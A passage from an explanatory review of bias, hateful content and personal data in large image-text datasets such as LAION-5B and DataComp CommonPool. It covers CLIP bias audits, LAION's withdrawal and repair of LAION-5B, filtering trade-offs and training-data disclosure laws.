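Racial skew rose in three of the four comparisons, including both for the large model. That somewhat supports the worry about ViT-L/14. But the share of faces with a crime label hardly changed, whereas in the Chicago portraits it jumped from 12% to 77% for Black men. That jump seems to depend heavily on the labels and photographs. Skew is also a ratio, so when only 3% of faces receive a label, a small change in one group can alter it a great deal.

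In Al Sahili and colleagues' results, skew rose with more LAION data in 14 comparisons and fell in 10, across both models, both sets of photographs, race and gender, and all three kinds of label. This contradicts their statement that every measure of bias got worse. Some harmful changes in the small model did not involve crime. For example, the share of FairFace portraits whose top label described an unfriendly or cold personality rose from 16% at the smaller data size to 42% at the larger.

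An earlier test found the opposite trend. *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision* (2023) gives models trained on LAION-2B-en a fairness score of 0.861, against 0.835 for those trained on the smaller LAION-400M (higher is fairer). Among models with the ViT-L/14 design, which had alarmed Birhane and colleagues, the LAION-400M version again scored lowest, and the LAION-2B-en version did about as well as OpenAI's.

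Models may also learn prejudices from larger datasets that they do not learn from smaller ones. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examines 43 CLIP models for human-like snap judgements of faces. Judgements about traits that nobody can see in a face, such as trustworthiness or sexuality, appeared only in models trained on the largest dataset. The paper suggests that a model which fits its culture's data more closely also picks up its subtler biases. This is the downside of the better coverage of rare material that Wang and colleagues found at 100 billion pairs.

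### Where the data comes from

Changing the source of the data can matter more than changing its amount. Al Sahili and colleagues compared OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with the LAION-400M version, which was trained on about as many image-text pairs. On FairFace, the skew between men and women for crime labels was 0.23 with OpenAI's data and 2.18 with LAION's. Going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs raised the gender skew only to 2.65. The skew between races was larger with OpenAI's data (5.28) than with LAION's (2.76), so neither source was fairer overall.

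*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a much larger comparison. It covers 131 CLIP models, with 102 million to 5 billion parameters, trained on 26 datasets, and finds that the choice of training data predicted the models' biases. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024), a study from Boddeti's group, covers more than 100 OpenCLIP models and also finds differences between training datasets. When the models classified people in FairFace as men or women, the more accurate models tended to be less fair. Models trained on DataComp's filtered data were among the more accurate and less fair, so selecting data for accuracy does not guarantee fairness either.

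Girrbach and colleagues traced bias to particular captions. In LAION-400M, they found that crime-related words accompany people labelled as Black 51% more often than expected from their share of the dataset, and people labelled as Middle Eastern about three times as often as expected. To test whether models learn such patterns, the team took 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated how often the images matching each word show women rather than men. They then measured whether a CLIP model trained on the dataset places each word closer to pictures of women or of men.

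A straight-line relationship with the data accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in how much words lean male or female, depending on the photographs used. The figure was about 64% for the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on other LAION data. These percentages measure how well the data predicts a word's lean, not how much of a model's bias the data causes. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions pair these words with people who are not white.

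If models mostly learn such proportions, adding data should change both their prejudices and the share of hateful text only when it changes the make-up of the data. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because going from the smaller to the larger of the same two datasets increased "criminal" predictions in some model designs and reduced them in others.

None of these audits trained its own models to isolate the effect of dataset size. A cleaner experiment would draw random subsets of different sizes from one dataset, train several copies of each model design for the same number of examples, and test them all with more than one list of labels. For now, the evidence is too mixed to establish that prejudice generally grows with data. It also gives developers no reason to expect that more data will remove prejudice, and a model that improves on ImageNet can get worse at labelling people.

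## Audits, documentation and the case for large open datasets

Size alone is a poor guide to how much hateful text a dataset holds or how prejudiced a model trained on it will be, so someone has to check each dataset and model. Birhane and colleagues want such checks to become a normal part of building them. Across their three papers they make these requests:

- Independent auditors should examine datasets, with computing power paid for by a coalition of funders, regulators and researchers. Birhane and colleagues consider companies' audits of themselves less credible, and outsiders often cannot afford the work. Downloading LAION-2B-en alone takes 6.2 terabytes of storage.
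- Dataset builders should publish the raw scores of several text and image detectors, instead of labels based on one preset cut-off. A developer whose model will illustrate children's stories needs a stricter filter than one who generates stock photos.
- Builders should give written reasons for choices such as the similarity threshold, which LAION lowered without explaining why.
- Researchers should report common measures of harm beside accuracy. Otherwise users can't compare datasets without running their own tests.
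- Bias checks should not be confined to tiny samples. As Birhane and colleagues point out in the FAccT paper, OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs but tested it for racial bias on 10,000 pictures of faces.
- The law should give independent auditors access to training data, because many companies keep it secret.

The first request responds to an imbalance between the resources needed to collect a dataset and those available to audit it. Schuhmann and colleagues' LAION-5B paper describes collecting the images with about 300 small cloud computers, each with one gigabyte of memory. The auditors noticed an overwhelming number of screenshots among the images but lacked the resources to count them.

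There is also a good case for publishing more than a filter's accuracy, because if 3% of a dataset's images are unsafe, a filter that passes every image is 97% accurate. Users need to know what a filter misses and what it wrongly removes at several cut-offs.

The June 2023 preprint gives an example of how much a threshold's effect depends on the scoring model. Birhane and colleagues scored four portraits of Black people against the caption "A photo of a criminal". All four pairs scored below 0.28 with the model trained on LAION-400M and above it with the one trained on LAION-2B-en, so a filter using the second model would have accepted them into a new dataset. The case is hypothetical, since LAION actually filtered with a model from OpenAI, but it shows that documenting only a number like 0.28 is not enough.

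The complaint about tiny samples is weaker. A test's precision depends on how many faces it uses, and hardly at all on the size of the training set. With 10,000 faces, a measured error rate of 14% is accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points. The authors' own portrait test used 597 people. A better reason to ask for more is that one collection of portraits can't represent all the ways people will use a model.

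### LAION's defence

When LAION (2024) announced a repaired version of LAION-5B, it argued that research on large models needs web-scale data, because these models improve as data, model size and computing power grow. If only companies hold such data, nobody else can reproduce their results or trace a model's faults to their source. LAION named GPT, Claude and Gemini as closed models, and added that even Llama, Mistral and Gemma, which anyone can download, come without their training data or a full account of how their makers assembled it.

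On this view, openness is also safer, because anyone can inspect the data and report problems. LAION says that it takes full responsibility for the accuracy of what it publishes, but that a non-profit with limited resources "cannot single-handedly rectify all publicly available online information".

The datasets' history gives this argument some support. Schuhmann and colleagues say that outside audits of LAION-400M, including the one by Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, led them to improve the tagging of inappropriate content in LAION-5B. Outside researchers have also repaired open data themselves. In *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025) examined the data used to pretrain LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, and released a version with 7,531 toxic image-text pairs removed.

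LAION's warnings became stronger over time. The short 2021 paper on LAION-400M, by Schuhmann and colleagues, puts the share of sexual images at less than 1% and does not advise limiting the dataset to research. The later LAION-5B paper says that its dataset is not a finished product, recommends it in its current form only for academic research, and advises against using it in deployed systems without careful study of the resulting models' biases.

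Companies used LAION-5B despite the warning. According to Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, the makers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Imagen all disclosed training on parts of it. A warning in a paper doesn't bind anyone who downloads the data, and LAION itself acknowledges that industry often trains on open datasets.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

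On December 19, 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset that day and asked everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the links. On August 30, 2024, it released Re-LAION-5B, from which it had removed 2,236 links.

To find the links to abuse images, LAION compared hashes, which are short codes computed from files and used to identify them. It already had hashes for the images in LAION-5B, and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Thiel gave it lists of hashes of known abuse images. This let it identify the links without opening them.

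| Source of the hashes | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 18 |
| David Thiel, Stanford | 1,714 |
| All three, as LAION reports the total | 2,236 |

The three rows add up to 2,861, so some links must have matched more than one list. The two child protection organisations account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089, or nearly half, matched only Thiel's list and would have stayed in the dataset without the outside audit.

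LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. That bound applies only to images the three sources already knew about, since a list of hashes can't identify an image nobody has recorded. Hashes of the kind LAION used also stop matching an image once someone resizes it.

LAION also complained that it learned of the report from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or even months. Security researchers usually warn the affected organisation first. An earlier warning would have let LAION take down its own copy sooner, but it would have done less about the copies that others had already downloaded.

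Both sides can cite the episode in their favor. For LAION, it shows the value of openness, because an outsider could find the links after LAION had published them, while nobody outside the companies can search a closed dataset for the same material. LAION could then publish a corrected list, and owners of old copies can clean them by deleting every link missing from the new version. The missing links include tens of millions of harmless ones, so comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which links led to abuse material.

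For the critics, the episode shows the harm in releasing a dataset before checking it. The links stayed in circulation for more than a year, and deleting them does not change a model that has already trained on the images. The images made up about one pair in 2.6 million, too small a share to show up in any accuracy score, but they are unacceptable in a dataset of any size.

LAION's figures strengthen the critics' case. Its image filter had already given most of the illegal images a very high unsafe score, but LAION had used the score only to tag images, not to remove them. The main version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out 65 million pairs (1.1% of the original) that had both a very high score and suspicious keywords in the text. LAION could have applied a similar rule before the first release with little loss to research. It now says that filters alone are not reliable enough and urges everyone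 who builds datasets from the web to use hash lists as well.

### Where the two sides differ

The two sides agree on more than the tone of the papers suggests. Birhane and colleagues call open access "a crucial prerequisite" for independent audits and describe open datasets as an important first step towards accountability. They could not have done their own work on closed data. LAION welcomes scrutiny and thanked Thiel for his. The two sides still disagree about whether checking has to come before release, who should pay for it, and whether repairing a dataset after release is enough.

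The case for checking a dataset before release is strong for illegal images, because hash lists exist and the harm can't be undone later. Hateful text is harder to check because there is no agreed list, but a builder could at least publish an estimate of how much the dataset contains. Boddeti and his co-authors made their estimate with a free classifier and without downloading any images.

A small non-profit may not be able to afford much more than that. But LAION-5B had commercial backers, and Schuhmann and colleagues thank Hugging Face and Stability AI for continuous financial support. It seems fair to expect companies that build products on an open dataset to help pay for checking it. If open publishers bear the whole burden, others may decide it is safer to keep their data secret. Legal access to closed datasets, which the authors request, would reduce that incentive.

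### Personal data in CommonPool

The DataComp team took more precautions before release than LAION had. It ran a safety filter on its pool, CommonPool, supplied software that blurs faces, and warned in a datasheet that the pool very likely contained sensitive data.

Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in the DataComp team's dataset. They estimate that at least 136,000 of the images are people's résumés and that the face-blurring software missed at least 100 million real faces. In the DataComp team's own tests, the software found about 90.5% of faces, a rate that would leave about 95 million unblurred in a collection with a billion faces. Users can also turn the blurring off, and the published coordinates of each face make it easier to extract faces from the images.

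This problem comes from the dataset's size, whatever happens to the error rate. It also limits what documentation alone can do. The DataComp team disclosed the risk and said the pool was for academic research, but released its list of links under a licence that allows commercial use. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded DataComp's datasets, including smaller subsets, 2.2 million times.

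People who find themselves in such a dataset have little recourse. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked to have them removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, since LAION only links to them. EU data protection law makes no general exception for personal data that is already public, whereas California's privacy law excludes much of it. Hong and colleagues want lawmakers to narrow exceptions for public data.

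### What filtering can cost

Stricter filtering can also remove the writing of the groups it is meant to protect. Birhane and colleagues accept that filters can "censor and erase marginalized languages, identities, and experiences" when nobody examines the context. Their NeurIPS paper cites research in which classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets flagged tweets in African-American English as abusive much more often than other tweets. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which tests 16 automated filters on African American Language, notes that the blocklist for C4, a widely used collection of web text, also removes a disproportionate amount of text in that language. This risk is another reason to publish raw scores and let others check what a cut-off removes.

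Some researchers also doubt that removing toxic text makes models safer. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter language models on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of five points. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 (lower is better) for the models' responses to one set of prompts.

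| Correction after training | Clean data only | With 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Further training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. The model trained on toxic text was worse without any correction but better with every correction in the table. Li and colleagues attribute this to a model trained on enough toxic text representing toxicity more distinctly, which lets developers suppress it with less damage to everything else. Strong steering still made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and the benefit of training on toxic text shrank when its share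 of the data rose above 10%.

The result from Li and colleagues seriously challenges the assumption that less toxic data is always better, but it gives little support to unchecked scraping. They chose the amount and source of the toxic text, and a developer who wants to copy them has to know what is already in the data. They also used small language models rather than models that match images with text. If developers release a model openly, users can skip the corrections and get the more toxic version.

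Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. Their method cut the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful output from 38.8% to 8.4%. But it combined filtering with labelling unsafe text and rewriting harmful text into educational material, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

How well filtering works may depend on what developers want to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats gave models lasting protection, even against later tampering, and contrasts this with weaker results for toxicity. A plausible reason is that a model must be trained on specialist facts to reproduce them, but can assemble an insult from ordinary words. The method matters too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removing individual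 words or word fragments on an unwanted subject made it easier to train a model to refuse questions about it, while removing whole documents did not.

### Disclosure in 2026

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes data filtering as the most common way to make a language model safer during its initial training, but outsiders can seldom check how well the filtering worked.

Two laws make developers disclose some information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty began in August 2025 for new models, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. California's AB 2013 gave developers of generative AI until January 1, 2026, to post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information and whether they cleaned it. These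 summaries are a step towards the documentation that Birhane and colleagues want, but neither duty gives independent auditors access to the data or requires developers to measure how much hateful text it contains.

Developers' voluntary disclosures can be equally general. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, says that the model's developers removed duplicates, sexual and other unsafe content, and sensitive personal information from its training data. Its passage on filtering doesn't give the cut-offs, the error rates or the amount removed, so a reader can't tell whether the filters worked or whose writing they deleted.

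Researchers who want to study the data itself still depend on open datasets. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes LAION's datasets as the most common choice for reproducing CLIP. Published audits therefore contain far more evidence about the faults of open datasets than about the faults of closed datasets, which may be better or worse.
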